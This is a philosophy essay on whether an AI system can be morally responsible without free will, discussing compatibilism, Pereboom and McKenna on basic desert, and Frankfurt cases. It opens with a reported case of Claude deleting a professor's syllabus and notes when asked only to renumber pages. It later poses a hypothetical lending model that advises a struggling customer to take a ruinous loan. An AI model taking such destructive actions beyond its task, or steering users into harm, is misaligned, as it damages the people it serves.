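# Whether an Artificial System Can Be Morally Responsible Without Free Will

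## What free will and moral responsibility mean

An agent is morally responsible for an action when others can properly praise or blame the agent for it. Free will is a kind of control over one's own choices and actions, and on the traditional view nobody can be morally responsible without it. Philosophers developed both ideas with humans in mind, but artificial systems now do things for which people would blame a human. This raises the question of whether either idea applies to such systems, and whether one could apply without the other.

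In 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his entire current syllabus and a year of lecture notes in constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology, in which it attributed the loss to "my own carelessness". Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a warning.

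Whether Claude was free when it deleted the files and whether it is to blame are separate questions. Many people would treat them as one, reasoning that a program is not free, so nobody can sensibly blame it. Claude's apology doesn't help answer either question. Carelessness is a fault, and confessing to a fault means accepting blame for it. But a language model composes its sentences from patterns in human writing, and people who lose someone else's work usually apologise, so the same words could have appeared whether or not there was anything like carelessness behind them.

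### Determinism and the main positions

An old worry about human freedom comes from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago allowed only one future, which included every human decision made since.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) sets out its best-known defence, the Consequence Argument of Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, a person's acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature. What happened before she was born is not up to her, and neither are the laws, so her present acts are not up to her either.

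Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes and many after him argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint, and that a person is free to do otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. That conditional can be true even if determinism is. Critics reply with the case of a man whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he cannot choose to go outside. It may well be true that he would go out if he chose to, yet he is not free to go. Later compatibilists have mostly looked for a better account of freedom than the simple conditional. One such account is guidance control, which means acting from one's own process of responding to reasons, whether or not one could have done otherwise. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

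Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) combines incompatibilism with the belief that people have free will, so libertarians must hold that at least some human choices are not determined. Luck is a persistent problem for this view, because if nothing about the agent settles which way an undetermined choice goes, it is hard to see how the agent controls it.

Free will scepticism is the view that nobody has the control required for basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise just because of what one knowingly did. Hard determinists such as Spinoza came to a view of this kind because they thought determinism was true. Most sceptics today do not base their argument on physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains, Derk Pereboom and others argue that people lack this control whether their acts are determined by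 factors beyond them or undetermined in the way that the most plausible libertarian theories propose.

A computer's basic operations are deterministic, but List points out that if compatibilism is correct, this does not by itself rule out free will in an AI system, any more than a deterministic brain would in a person. If the sceptics are right, neither Claude nor Baude has the freedom that desert requires.

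### Two definitions of free will

So far, "free will" has meant an unspecified kind of control. There are two quite different ways to define that control.

Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, defines free will as the strongest sort of control in action required for a core sense of moral responsibility, which he distinguishes by desert. In this report, "free will in the responsibility sense" means whatever control an agent needs to be morally responsible in that sense. The definition leaves open whether this control consists in being able to do otherwise, being the source of the act, or something else, so a theory of responsibility has to specify it. Many philosophers define free will this way, including Galen Strawson, Neil Levy, Alfred Mele and Manuel Vargas, and those who do so disagree about whether anyone has it.

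List, by contrast, defines free will as the capacity to choose between alternatives and control the resulting action, which he breaks down into intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. We can call this free will in the choice sense. The definition contains no moral terms. List calls free will a descriptive and explanatory notion and responsibility a normative one, and he thinks it plausible that great apes have free will although they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. On his view, then, free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

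The definition of free will matters even when only humans are considered, because two philosophers can agree about every power a person has and still disagree about whether she is free. Pereboom, replying to the compatibilist Daniel Dennett, agrees that people in a deterministic world would still shape, control and cause their actions in robust ways. He denies only that they would have the control that makes blame deserved. He remarks that if accepting these shared points were enough to make someone a compatibilist, virtually everyone in the debate would be one, including him.

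Suppose somebody says that Claude is responsible for the deleted files, in the sense that involves desert, but had no free will. If "free will" is used in the responsibility sense, to mean the control that this kind of responsibility requires, the claim is contradictory: it implies that Claude had all of that control and also lacked some of it. We can therefore reject the claim from the meaning of its words, without examining Claude.

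In the choice sense, the same assertion means that Claude deserves blame for the deletion even though it had no alternatives to choose between, or even though its own aims did not control what it did. This may well be false, and List would say it is, since he makes free will a necessary condition for responsibility. But the assertion is not self-contradictory, so he needs an argument against it. Harry Frankfurt tried to show in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act she could not have avoided. Anyone who accepts his examples and counts having alternatives as part of free will already believes that humans can be responsible without free will.

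Freedom without responsibility is possible on both definitions, because philosophers seldom treat control as the only condition for responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect may have had perfect control over her hand, yet not be responsible for the explosion because she didn't know the switch would cause it.

Both separations have had defenders in the debate about people. John Martin Fischer holds that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility even if it rules out the freedom to do otherwise. Bruce Waller holds that free will can exist in a natural world but moral responsibility cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both as exceptions to the practice of defining free will in terms of moral responsibility. Its entry on free will also cites an earlier book of Fischer's as an example of that practice, which suggests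 how unsettled the term's meaning is.

Pereboom defines free will as the control that desert requires. Even on this definition, an agent without free will might be responsible in a sense that doesn't involve desert.

### Senses of responsibility

Suppose that Nora, a teaching assistant, is asked to renumber the pages of a professor's lecture notes. The program warns her that her next step will erase the folder. She has a train to catch, so she clicks without looking for a copy, and the professor loses a year of notes.

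Nora caused the loss, but a power cut or a toddler at the keyboard could have caused it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this causal responsibility from moral responsibility, and then describes several kinds of moral responsibility.

Attributability is the sense of responsibility in which an act shows something good or bad about the agent and so warrants judging the agent by it. Nora's click shows how little she cared about the professor's work compared with catching a train, which is grounds for thinking her inconsiderate. If a hypnotist had made her click, the click would show nothing about her. Gary Watson, who contrasted attributability with accountability in a 1996 paper, thought that conduct attributable to a person reveals their basic view of what is worth caring about. On some accounts, it does so even if the person could not have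 acted differently.

An agent is responsible in the sense of answerability when others can properly ask it for its reasons for acting. The professor can fairly ask Nora why she went ahead, because her decision expressed her judgment about what mattered. T. M. Scanlon and Hilary Bok defend an account along these lines. If Nora's reasons are poor, the professor may ask her to reconsider what she did or to apologize.

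An accountable agent can also properly be held to demands and met with resentment or sanctions, as when the professor is angry with Nora and the department docks her pay. Because such treatment hurts, it has to be fair, so accountability has conditions that attributability does not. Suppose Nora was raised to believe that other people's work counts for nothing, and she cannot see why anyone minds. Her click still shows disregard for the professor, but it is much less clear whether punishing her is fair. Watson thought this kind of blame should perhaps be softened when someone's circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn the standard. Scanlon and Angela Smith disagree. They think that if an act is attributable to Nora, others may already hold her accountable for it.

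Nora deserves blame in the basic desert sense if she deserves it just because of what she knowingly did, and not because blaming her has good effects or rests on an agreement that everyone has reason to accept. Gregg Caruso and Stephen Morris offer a test for basic desert. They imagine an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when no reward or penalty can deter, reform or protect anybody. If it would still be right for this judge to treat Nora even slightly worse because of the notes, the reason can only be basic desert. Pereboom believes that no such reason exists. The next section covers his dispute with Michael McKenna on this point.

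To hold Nora responsible in the forward-looking sense is to aim at protecting others, repairing relations or improving her, without appealing to what she deserves. For example, the department takes away her access to shared folders until she has learned to heed warnings, and she and the professor talk so that they can work together again. Pereboom justifies blame by these aims, which he calls protection, reconciliation and moral formation, and he understands blame itself as a moral protest against what the wrongdoer did. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart defended an older, simpler version that treats blame as an incentive. R. Jay Wallace objects that Smart's account leaves out the attitude in blame, a backward-looking attitude toward the wrongdoer and what she did. An incentive theory also has trouble explaining why nobody should blame an innocent person when doing so would have useful effects.

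A free will sceptic can keep attributability, since judging that an act reflects badly on Nora does not appeal to basic desert. Pereboom also keeps answerability, on forward-looking grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes desert in its definition of accountability, whereas Pereboom wants to keep calling wrongdoers to account without appealing to desert.

All these authors write about persons. Asking whether the deletion of Baude's notes was attributable to Claude, or whether Claude can answer for it, extends their distinctions to a kind of agent they were not discussing.

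### How a neural network gets its dispositions

That extension is difficult partly because of how such systems come to behave as they do. A neural network is in effect a very long calculation that takes in numbers representing a text or an image, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces numbers representing a reply or an action. The multipliers are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

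The parameters begin as random numbers, and a computer adjusts them automatically during training. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained on passages of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further on scored answers, which gives it much of its manner, including its readiness to follow instructions. List describes the result as a system that generates new content from statistical patterns in its training data.

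Training gives a model a set of dispositions, some of which no engineer intended. Developers can write instructions telling a model to be careful with files, but its tendency to follow or break those instructions lies in its parameters. Such a model is an opaque learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from parameters set by training, which its makers did not write and cannot fully interpret. They can print out every number, but they cannot learn from the printout why the model deleted a folder that it was only supposed to renumber. The opacity is a matter of degree. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably track places and dates.

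Opacity does not make a system undetermined, since each multiplication still has just one result, and it is not evidence of freedom either. List argues that free will does not require unpredictability. His friends can always predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it. He adds that goals and beliefs may explain a system's behavior when the underlying algorithm does not, much as people explain one another's conduct without looking at neurons.

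Opacity does make it harder to tell whether the deletion shows anything bad about Claude, because that depends on what caused it. Something in the model may give little weight to a user's work, or the model may only have misread an instruction. The professor could ask Nora for an explanation and compare it with what he knows about her and about people in general. Claude can also answer when asked, but its answer is another output of the same parameters, and the professor has much less to check it against.

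### Four verdicts

There are four possible verdicts about Claude and the lost notes: Claude is both free and responsible, free but not responsible, responsible but not free, or neither.

Claude might be free and responsible. In that case, it chose the deletion over other things it could have done, and it deserves some kind of blame. List thinks AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility, provided they also become capable of moral thought.

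Claude might have free will without being morally responsible. It would then be like the great apes as List describes them, which choose and control what they do but cannot weigh it morally.

An artificial system might be morally responsible without having free will. For responsibility that involves desert, the responsibility sense of free will rules this out, as shown above, but the choice sense leaves it open. For attributability, answerability and forward-looking responsibility, both senses leave it open. For instance, someone could hold that the deletion showed a real disregard for Baude's work and reflects badly on Claude, even though nothing else could have happened.

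It might also be neither. In that case, the deletion of Baude's files was like a disk failure, and if anyone is to blame, it is a human, perhaps somebody at Anthropic, or Baude himself for giving the program access to his only working copy.

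## Pereboom and McKenna on desert and the freedom that blame requires

Derk Pereboom and Michael McKenna, who wrote a textbook on free will together, disagree about what the free will debate is about. Pereboom thinks it is about basic desert. If the professor justifies blaming Nora by saying that blame will make her more careful, Nora needs only enough freedom to learn from criticism, and everyone can agree that people have that much even if determinism is true. Pereboom thinks a philosopher who offers such a justification as a solution to the free will problem is addressing a different question.

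McKenna, a compatibilist at the University of Arizona, disputed this in the *Journal of Ethics* in 2019. Pereboom and Dana Nelkin, of the University of California, San Diego, replied in the same issue, and McKenna answered them in *Further Reflections on The Free Will Debate and Basic Desert* (2019). The dispute matters for artificial systems. If Pereboom is right, responsibility without basic desert requires only an uncontroversial kind of freedom, which a machine might have. If McKenna is right, someone who abandons desert may still face a hard question about freedom.

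### Fairness and contract as grounds for blame

McKenna agrees with Pereboom that some ways of justifying blame do not rely on basic desert, but he denies that all of them are obviously compatible with determinism. To show this, he proposes fairness and contract as two grounds for blame that do not rely on basic desert but still require a freedom that determinism might threaten.

McKenna takes the appeal to fairness from R. Jay Wallace, who argues that holding people responsible means being subject to resentment, indignation or guilt in one's dealings with them. Wallace thinks this is fair only if those people can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly. He argues that people can have these powers in a deterministic world, and that accountability does not require free will. McKenna does not adopt that conclusion.

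The traditional dispute about free will and determinism can arise from fairness, without any mention of desert. Gary Watson's idea is that a sanction is fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid it. Pamela Hieronymi (2019) observes that this fits the common intuition that if determinism is true, holding people responsible is unjust, and not merely confused. She also asks why fairness should require such an opportunity, which people tend to take for granted. If the past and the laws of nature fixed Nora's click before she was born, an incompatibilist will say that she never had the opportunity to avoid it. A compatibilist will say that she did, since she would have kept the notes if she had stopped to read the warning.

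The appeal to a contract comes from James Lenman, who justifies blame by principles that people could reasonably accept as terms for living together. Under these principles wrongdoers do deserve blame, but the desert is not basic, because it rests on the agreement. Lenman considers the thought that anyone who sees another person go badly wrong might have done the same with worse luck. He replies that people can still reasonably accept the gamble of living under such principles. McKenna thinks this justification also carries a strong freedom condition, presumably because a person who agrees to take the blame for her wrongs will want to know that she can avoid committing them. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether determinism leaves her able to do so.

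McKenna also has to say what the two sides have in common, if it isn't desert. Otherwise a compatibilist who talks about fairness and an incompatibilist who talks about desert may just mean different things by "free will". He answers that both are discussing the actual practice of blaming. Both can ask whether anything justifies how people resent, excuse and confront one another, and what freedom that justification requires.

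### Pereboom's replies and McKenna's answers

Pereboom replied that fairness is no alternative to basic desert. He argued that basic fairness, his term for fairness that does not itself rest on good effects or an agreement, does not differ from basic desert in any way that matters for blame. He challenged McKenna to find a penalty or reward that one of them would justify and the other would not. The two do differ when goods are being distributed, but blaming Nora does not involve distributing goods. For example, if God gave everyone the same talents and possessions, that might be fair although nobody had deserved them.

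McKenna answers that Wallace's notion of fairness is weaker than basic desert. Wallace writes that wrongdoers with the right powers deserve blame, but he explains that he means only that blaming them would not be unfair, so they would have no complaint. Basic desert, as McKenna understands it, also provides a reason in favour of blaming them. Nora might have no complaint if the professor is angry with her, even if there is no reason in favour of his anger. McKenna admits that Wallace's text also gives some support to Pereboom's reading. He grants too that Pereboom may be right about what fairness is, in which case Wallace was entitled to a further conclusion that he did not draw.

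McKenna has two reservations. Fairness seems to him comparative, since people are treated fairly or unfairly in relation to how others are or would be treated, whereas what someone deserves depends on her and what she did. He then tries to meet Pereboom's challenge with a case in which God creates a world with a single inhabitant, Zappa, who makes great works of art and also defiles some of the natural beauty around him. If God praised Zappa for the art and punished him for the damage, Zappa would plausibly deserve both. But McKenna doubts it makes sense to call this treatment fair, because there is nobody to compare Zappa with.

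The example may prove too much. Many people would call it unfair for God to punish Zappa for something he could not possibly have understood to be wrong, even if nobody else existed. It seems Wallace would too, since his principle against holding people accountable when they lack self-control involves no comparison. If McKenna insists that fairness is always comparative, he undermines the notion he borrowed from Wallace. McKenna does not claim that the case is decisive, and he points out that even if Pereboom is right about fairness, the contract remains as a separate ground.

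Pereboom next replied that whether the current practice of blaming can be justified by its effects, or by a contract, is an empirical question. The answer depends on what the effects are and what it would be rational to agree to. If the effects did justify the practice, he could endorse it and still be an incompatibilist, so endorsing it cannot be what separates the two sides. He cites Daniel Dennett's suggestion that there may be practical reasons to treat people as though they were morally responsible even if nobody can justify the claim that they are.

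McKenna concedes that such a justification is possible and that philosophy alone cannot rule it out. But a justification like Dennett's would have people act as if something were true. For example, a department might scold Nora because it finds that scolding improves her work, even though no one there believes she is responsible. McKenna therefore excludes purely useful pretence and limits the dispute to justifications on which at least some of the judgments people make in blaming are true or well grounded.

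Pereboom believes that much ordinary blame presupposes basic desert. If he is right, an account that leaves out basic desert describes a different practice, and McKenna would be changing the subject after all. McKenna replies that people could drop the presupposition and carry on with recognisably the same practice. This is probably the weakest step in his argument, because he offers little to show which parts of the practice are essential, and someone angry about losing a year's work may feel that desert is the whole point of blame.

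Pereboom also objected to a suggestion in McKenna's first article that responsibility without basic desert is lesser or watered down. Pereboom regards the other grounds for holding people responsible as profound and of the greatest importance. McKenna concedes that he chose his words recklessly and says he meant only that these grounds are supposed to need a less demanding kind of freedom. He takes no position on their moral weight, though he notes that Robert Kane thinks human life would lose some of its value without the freedom that true responsibility requires.

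### Nelkin on what fits and what is deserved

Nelkin (2019), in *Desert, Free Will, and Our Moral Responsibility Practices*, accepts that someone could justify blame by appealing to free will without mentioning desert, but she argues that the practice of blaming involves desert anyway. People who resent someone are arguably committed to ideas about what that person deserves, so a contract that permitted resentment would also involve desert. She suspects that Wallace's notion of fairness depends on desert too, since what we can reasonably demand of people may depend on what they deserve.

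McKenna replies that there is a thinner notion of reasonableness that does not involve desert. It is unreasonable to expect a toaster to calculate his taxes, or his four-year-old to carry barbells to the attic, simply because they can't. In the same way, it would be unreasonable to apply the rules of a fair agreement to agents from whom it is pointless to require compliance. Desert involves more, because it concerns what others owe a person because of how she has behaved.

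It is less clear that such a thin notion of reasonableness can lead to a contested kind of freedom, as McKenna needs it to. A toaster cannot calculate taxes whether or not determinism is true, but Nora can read a warning, at least in the everyday sense of "can". An incompatibilist would have to argue that a person whose choices the past has fixed is relevantly like the toaster. That argument needs premises about ability that do not follow from reasonableness alone.

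Nelkin also questions an assumption that Pereboom and McKenna share, that blame is what a blameworthy person deserves. Nelkin suggests that blame is justified because it fits what the person did, roughly as amusement fits a joke, and that desert justifies the harm that comes to the wrongdoer. Blame can then be justified without desert when it does no harm. A guilty person may profit from being blamed, or even enjoy it.

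That last observation does not trouble McKenna. Suppose Sofia trains hardest and wins a race, but a piano falls on her as she walks to the podium. She still deserved the prize, and a wrongdoer can likewise deserve painful blame even if the blame he receives doesn't hurt. McKenna worries more that blaming people to their faces is liable to harm them, and he doesn't think a response can justify that harm just by being fitting. Still, he calls the proposal exciting and is reluctant to reject it. Under the proposal, blame would still require freedom, since Nelkin thinks that the same conditions, which concern the quality of the agent's opportunity, make an agent both a fit object of blame and deserving of harm.

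### Why the free will debate should outlive basic desert

McKenna ends his reply by explaining why it matters whether the free will debate depends on basic desert. He says basic desert might be indefensible for reasons unrelated to freedom. It may imply that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, or at least not merely as a means, an idea that T. M. Scanlon and others reject. If they are right, and if basic desert defines the free will debate, then the debate was defective from the beginning, whichever side has the better arguments about determinism. McKenna thinks free will is too persistent a problem to disappear for such a reason. If blame has other grounds that also require freedom, the problem remains even if basic desert is indefensible.

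Elsewhere McKenna tries to show that basic desert is defensible. He makes the central argument in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (2019) and extends it to punishment in his book *Responsibility & Desert* (2024), where he offers a best case for desert rather than an unqualified defence.

The argument builds on McKenna's conversational theory of moral responsibility, in which an act's meaning depends on its quality of will (the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that it expresses). Nora's click is like the opening remark in a conversation. The professor's anger is a reply to it, and her apology or excuse is a reply to him. In McKenna's example, Leslie makes what Daphne takes to be a racist remark about Hispanics, and Daphne responds by not inviting Leslie to lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs, which means something only because Daphne would normally have done so.

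Blame of this kind can harm the wrongdoer in three ways: others withdraw from her, their demands for an explanation intrude on her private life, and the blame upsets her. McKenna accepts that a reply can be perfectly apt without justifying these harms, so the theory needs something more. He believes that fairness or a contract could supply it, but he explores basic desert. His thesis is that harming a blameworthy person in these limited ways is noninstrumentally good, meaning good not merely because it serves some further end, and that this gives others a reason to blame her. Showing only that blame is permissible would not be enough, because that provides no reason to blame her that could weigh against the harm.

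To support the thesis, McKenna compares two possible worlds in which someone makes a hurtful racist remark. In one, nothing happens to her as a result, and in the other, people are angry and a little distant, and she feels it. McKenna thinks the second world is better because she deserved it. He acknowledges that some readers will see only one harm added to another.

McKenna argues that the harms of blame are good partly because blame expresses a commitment to the moral community and aims to sustain its bonds. Pereboom replies that this would make them good only in the way that the pain of a vaccination is good, as something we accept for the sake of a benefit. McKenna answers with the example of grief. He thinks a person who felt no grief at her mother's death would have a poorer life, even if grieving had no useful effects. Nelkin objects that the love is good and the pain merely comes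 with it. McKenna denies that the two can be separated. He argues that, for creatures like us, the pain is part of how love is expressed after a loss, and the value belongs to the whole. He grants that a world in which people could love without being liable to grief might be better still.

The analogy supports guilt more strongly than it supports blame, because a mourner's pain comes from her own love, whereas the professor inflicts his anger on Nora. McKenna's later work puts guilt near the centre. In *Michael McKenna's "Responsibility and Desert"* (2025), a short account of the book, he says that culpable people deserve to have others communicate their demands to them, and that the proper response is guilt suited to the particular wrong. On his view, a world is better if people feel bad about wronging others. He holds that harmful punishment is justified only where it helps bring about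 such guilt, and he thinks that prisons like those of the United States are too crude for the purpose.

McKenna keeps the harms small, which also lowers the amount of freedom that desert requires. Galen Strawson has described the freedom at issue as the kind that would make sense of someone deserving eternal torment in hell. McKenna agrees that no finite being could have that kind of freedom. He says that deserving a friend's coldness and an uncomfortable week might still require a fairly robust freedom, but one that ordinary people could have, though he does not claim to have shown that anyone does.

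### Objections to McKenna's account of desert

In *Responsibility and Desert*, a review published in November 2025, Adam Piovarchy thinks it unlikely that the comparison with grief will conclusively refute the sceptics, but he says it doesn't need to, because McKenna only has to show that basic desert is plausible. Piovarchy is more critical of McKenna's account of punishment, which treats it as forcing a serious wrongdoer to get the point while still respecting her as a partner in conversation. Piovarchy struggles to think of any other case in which forcing a point on people against their protests counts as persuading them or respecting their dignity.

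Piovarchy also finds McKenna's theory too flexible. If a prisoner already feels the right amount of guilt, further punishment seems redundant because the point has already been made. McKenna could answer that the punishment is still a fitting reply to the meaning of the original crime. That answer is not unreasonable, but a defender of the theory could give a similar one in almost any case, so it is hard to settle disagreements about what an act or a punishment means.

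McKenna defends anger, for example, by arguing that people can express it in a controlled and humane way. According to Piovarchy, even controlled anger often communicates that only self-control is keeping the speaker from doing harm. If the tendencies behind anger are indefensible and give it part of its meaning, that meaning may be indefensible too.

Leonhard Menges (2022), in *Responsibility, Free Will, and the Concept of Basic Desert*, raises a problem closer to the dispute with Pereboom. If deserving blame implies that harm can be noninstrumentally good, then anyone who thinks that harming people is never noninstrumentally good must deny that anyone is morally responsible in the basic desert sense. Menges counts Derek Parfit, Scanlon and List among those who hold this view about harm. They would become sceptics about responsibility without considering any argument about luck or determinism,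 which is very close to the outcome McKenna wanted to guard against.

Menges defines desert differently. On this account, people normally have a claim against others not to be blamed, and Nora deserves blame if, because of what she did and how she was when she did it, she has forfeited that claim and there is a reason to blame her. She can ask the professor to stop as a favour, but she cannot demand that he stop or tell him that he owes her an apology for his anger. The blame may hurt her without the hurt being good, just as someone can have reason to tell a friend an unwelcome truth but no reason to cause him pain. If Menges is right, basic desert does not imply that suffering is good, and McKenna has less reason to want to separate the free will debate from basic desert.

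In *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* (2022), Leigh Vicens instead tries to separate desert from freedom, arguing that people without free will could still deserve one particular response, protest. Vicens follows Robert Adams in holding that protest can be worthwhile even when it achieves nothing. Adams imagines the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer refusing to salute the Nazis, which harms him and has no effect, and finds the refusal admirable. Pereboom justifies protest by its results, whereas Vicens thinks an act can deserve it simply because it reflects something significant about the agent, such as what she cares about. Vicens does not conclude that people without free will are morally responsible in the sense that sceptics deny, or that they would deserve punishment.

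### What each ground would require of a machine

These philosophers are concerned with people, and in these arguments they do not extend their grounds for blame to machines. An extension could begin with McKenna's toaster. It is unreasonable to expect a toaster to calculate taxes because it cannot do arithmetic. Many AI models can, and Baude could reasonably expect Claude to renumber his pages without deleting them. This kind of reasonableness requires only that the machine be able to do the task.

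A pocket calculator meets the same condition. If it gives the wrong sum, it has failed a reasonable expectation, but its owner concludes that it is faulty and doesn't resent it. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* (2022), Gregg Caruso and Pereboom say that a lunar rover, or an AI system that finds and detonates landmines, can be "responsible" for its tasks in the way that a bridge inspector is responsible for bridges. They call this role responsibility and deny that it entails moral responsibility. A machine therefore needs almost no freedom to be subject to reasonable expectations, but failing them isn't enough to make it blameworthy.

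Fairness requires more, because on Wallace's principle a machine would have to grasp moral reasons and control its behaviour by them, not just produce correct sentences about other people's property. The fact that the notes were Baude's only working copy would have to affect what the machine did with them, and it would have to do so because of what losing them would mean to him. Developers can test part of this by changing the facts and checking whether the behaviour changes, although in an opaque learned system it is harder to establish why it changed. If fairness also requires an adequate opportunity to avoid the sanction, the argument about Nora and determinism arises again for the machine.

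Fairness is also hard to apply to machines. Wallace's principles protect people from blame about which they could rightly complain. Swearing at a toaster is not unfair to it, but that hardly shows that the toaster is accountable. The absence of unfairness bears on accountability only if unfair treatment was possible. That depends on whether anything can go badly for the machine, a question that comes up again with autonomous weapons.

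A contract could include machines in two ways. A machine might be a party to it, in which case it would need interests of its own and some ability to weigh the terms, since Lenman asks whether the gamble is reasonable for those who take it. Alternatively, people could agree among themselves on rules for machines, for example that an agent that deletes files without permission loses access to them. The machine would then need only enough freedom for the rule to be useful, but calling it blameworthy would mean little more than that the rule applies to it. Pereboom could reasonably object that this changes the subject. McKenna's claim that a contract requires a serious kind of freedom seems to hold only for the parties to it.

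Basic desert requires the most. On McKenna's account, a machine would have to do wrong knowingly and freely, and its act would have to express ill will or indifference. Blame would also have to be able to harm it in the ways he describes, by depriving it of company, intruding on its life or upsetting it, and ideally the machine would feel guilty. An AI system could have all the freedom that a compatibilist asks for and still not meet the other conditions. McKenna's conversation has to begin with an act that expressed some attitude towards Baude. Claude's apology to Baude looks like the wrongdoer's turn in that conversation, but it cannot supply the attitude afterwards. Piovarchy's complaint about flexibility is also stronger here, because people already disagree about what human acts mean and cannot even assume that a machine's acts have a meaning.

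On Menges's account, an agent deserves blame only if it has forfeited its claim against being blamed. Most people would not think that Baude wronged Claude if he shouted at it for something it hadn't done. If they are right, Claude has no such claim to forfeit, so it could not deserve blame however free it was.

Vicens's argument requires less of a machine than either of these. Protest has to respond to something the act reflects about the agent, but it does not have to hurt its target or override a claim. Baude's protest would be deserved only if the deletion reflected how little his work mattered to Claude.

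## A system that could not have answered otherwise

People who want to escape blame often say they had no choice. The excuse relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch. If a bully forced Kurt to take it, or a neurological disorder compelled him, blaming him no longer seems right.

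Incompatibilists use the principle to argue that if determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, nobody is responsible. Before 1969, both sides mostly accepted the principle and argued about whether determinism removes that ability. Defenders make an exception for someone who could have avoided the situation earlier. A man who turns violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from throwing a punch, but he is still responsible because he could have stayed sober. A trained model had no such earlier choice, because an automatic procedure set its parameters. So if the principle is true, the model can be responsible for an answer only if it could have given a different one at the time.

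In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that the principle is false. He noticed that in the usual examples, whatever removes the alternatives also produces the act. The bully makes it impossible for Kurt not to take the lunch, and he is also the reason Kurt takes it. Frankfurt looked for circumstances that would make an act unavoidable without producing it.

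In Frankfurt's best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action. He would then use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, whichever the reader thinks would leave Jones no alternative. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because everything happened just as it would have if Black had not been there.

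### A loan adviser and a filter that never acts

Frankfurt wrote about people. The machine case that follows is modelled on his, but it is new.

A lender uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Omar, who is behind on his rent, asks whether he should take out a second loan at 90% interest to pay off his first. The model answers that he should. Nobody instructed it to promote loans, and Omar's message contains enough information to show that he cannot repay this one. The lender has also installed a filter that checks each answer before the customer sees it and replaces any warning with a recommendation to borrow. The filter does not change this answer, but Omar would have received bad advice whatever the model wrote.

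The example doesn't yet threaten the principle. John Locke described a man whom others carry, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see. They lock the door, and when he wakes he gladly stays. He could not have left, but he could have decided to try the door, so we might hold him responsible for deciding to stay. Similarly, the model could not have got a warning through to Omar, but it could have written one.

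The filter has to work inside the model to remove that alternative. Suppose it monitors the network's internal calculations while the model processes Omar's message, and would alter them if they began to lead towards a warning. The calculations lead towards a recommendation on their own, so the filter never intervenes. In this case the model could not even have written a warning, and the filter still contributed nothing to the advice.

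Frankfurt's reasoning implies that if the model would have been responsible for the advice without the filter, it is also responsible with the filter in place. The example shows at most that a filter that never intervenes does not excuse the model. Someone who thinks the model is no more responsible than a pocket calculator has no reason here to change her mind, because she would think the same without the filter.

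Critics often object that Frankfurt's examples are too strange for us to learn much from them about ordinary responsibility. This objection is weaker here because developers routinely place automatic checks between a model and its users, although these checks are usually meant to stop harmful answers.

### The dilemma defence

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet are among those who answer Frankfurt with a dilemma. Black needs some prior sign of what Jones will do in order to know whether to intervene. Frankfurt suggested a twitch that always crosses Jones's face before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something before the decision determined it, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones can still decide the other way after Black has chosen to leave him alone,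 so he had an alternative.

The lending model could be built to fit either description. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. If its operators set it to always choose the most probable word, the calculations that the filter monitors already determine the answer, and an incompatibilist will say that the model was never responsible. If a genuinely random source picks among the words, the answer may still turn into a warning after the filter has let it pass. The model then has an alternative, though it is hard to see how the model controls it.

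Fischer accepts that the sign may determine the decision, and is even willing to suppose that Jones is then not responsible. But Black does nothing, so he cannot be the reason Jones is excused. If determinism excuses Jones, it must do so for some reason other than his lack of alternatives, and the principle is still false.

Pereboom, himself an incompatibilist, offers an example in which nothing settles the decision beforehand. Joe is deciding whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He will refrain only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he might go ahead. Whether such a reason occurs to him is undetermined. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe choose to cheat if it detects such a reason occurring to him. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats without the device intervening. Joe seems responsible even by a libertarian's standards. But he could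 not have decided to be honest, because he would first have needed the thought that triggers the device. The lending model's filter could work similarly, by checking for any sign that the model was taking Omar's interests into account.

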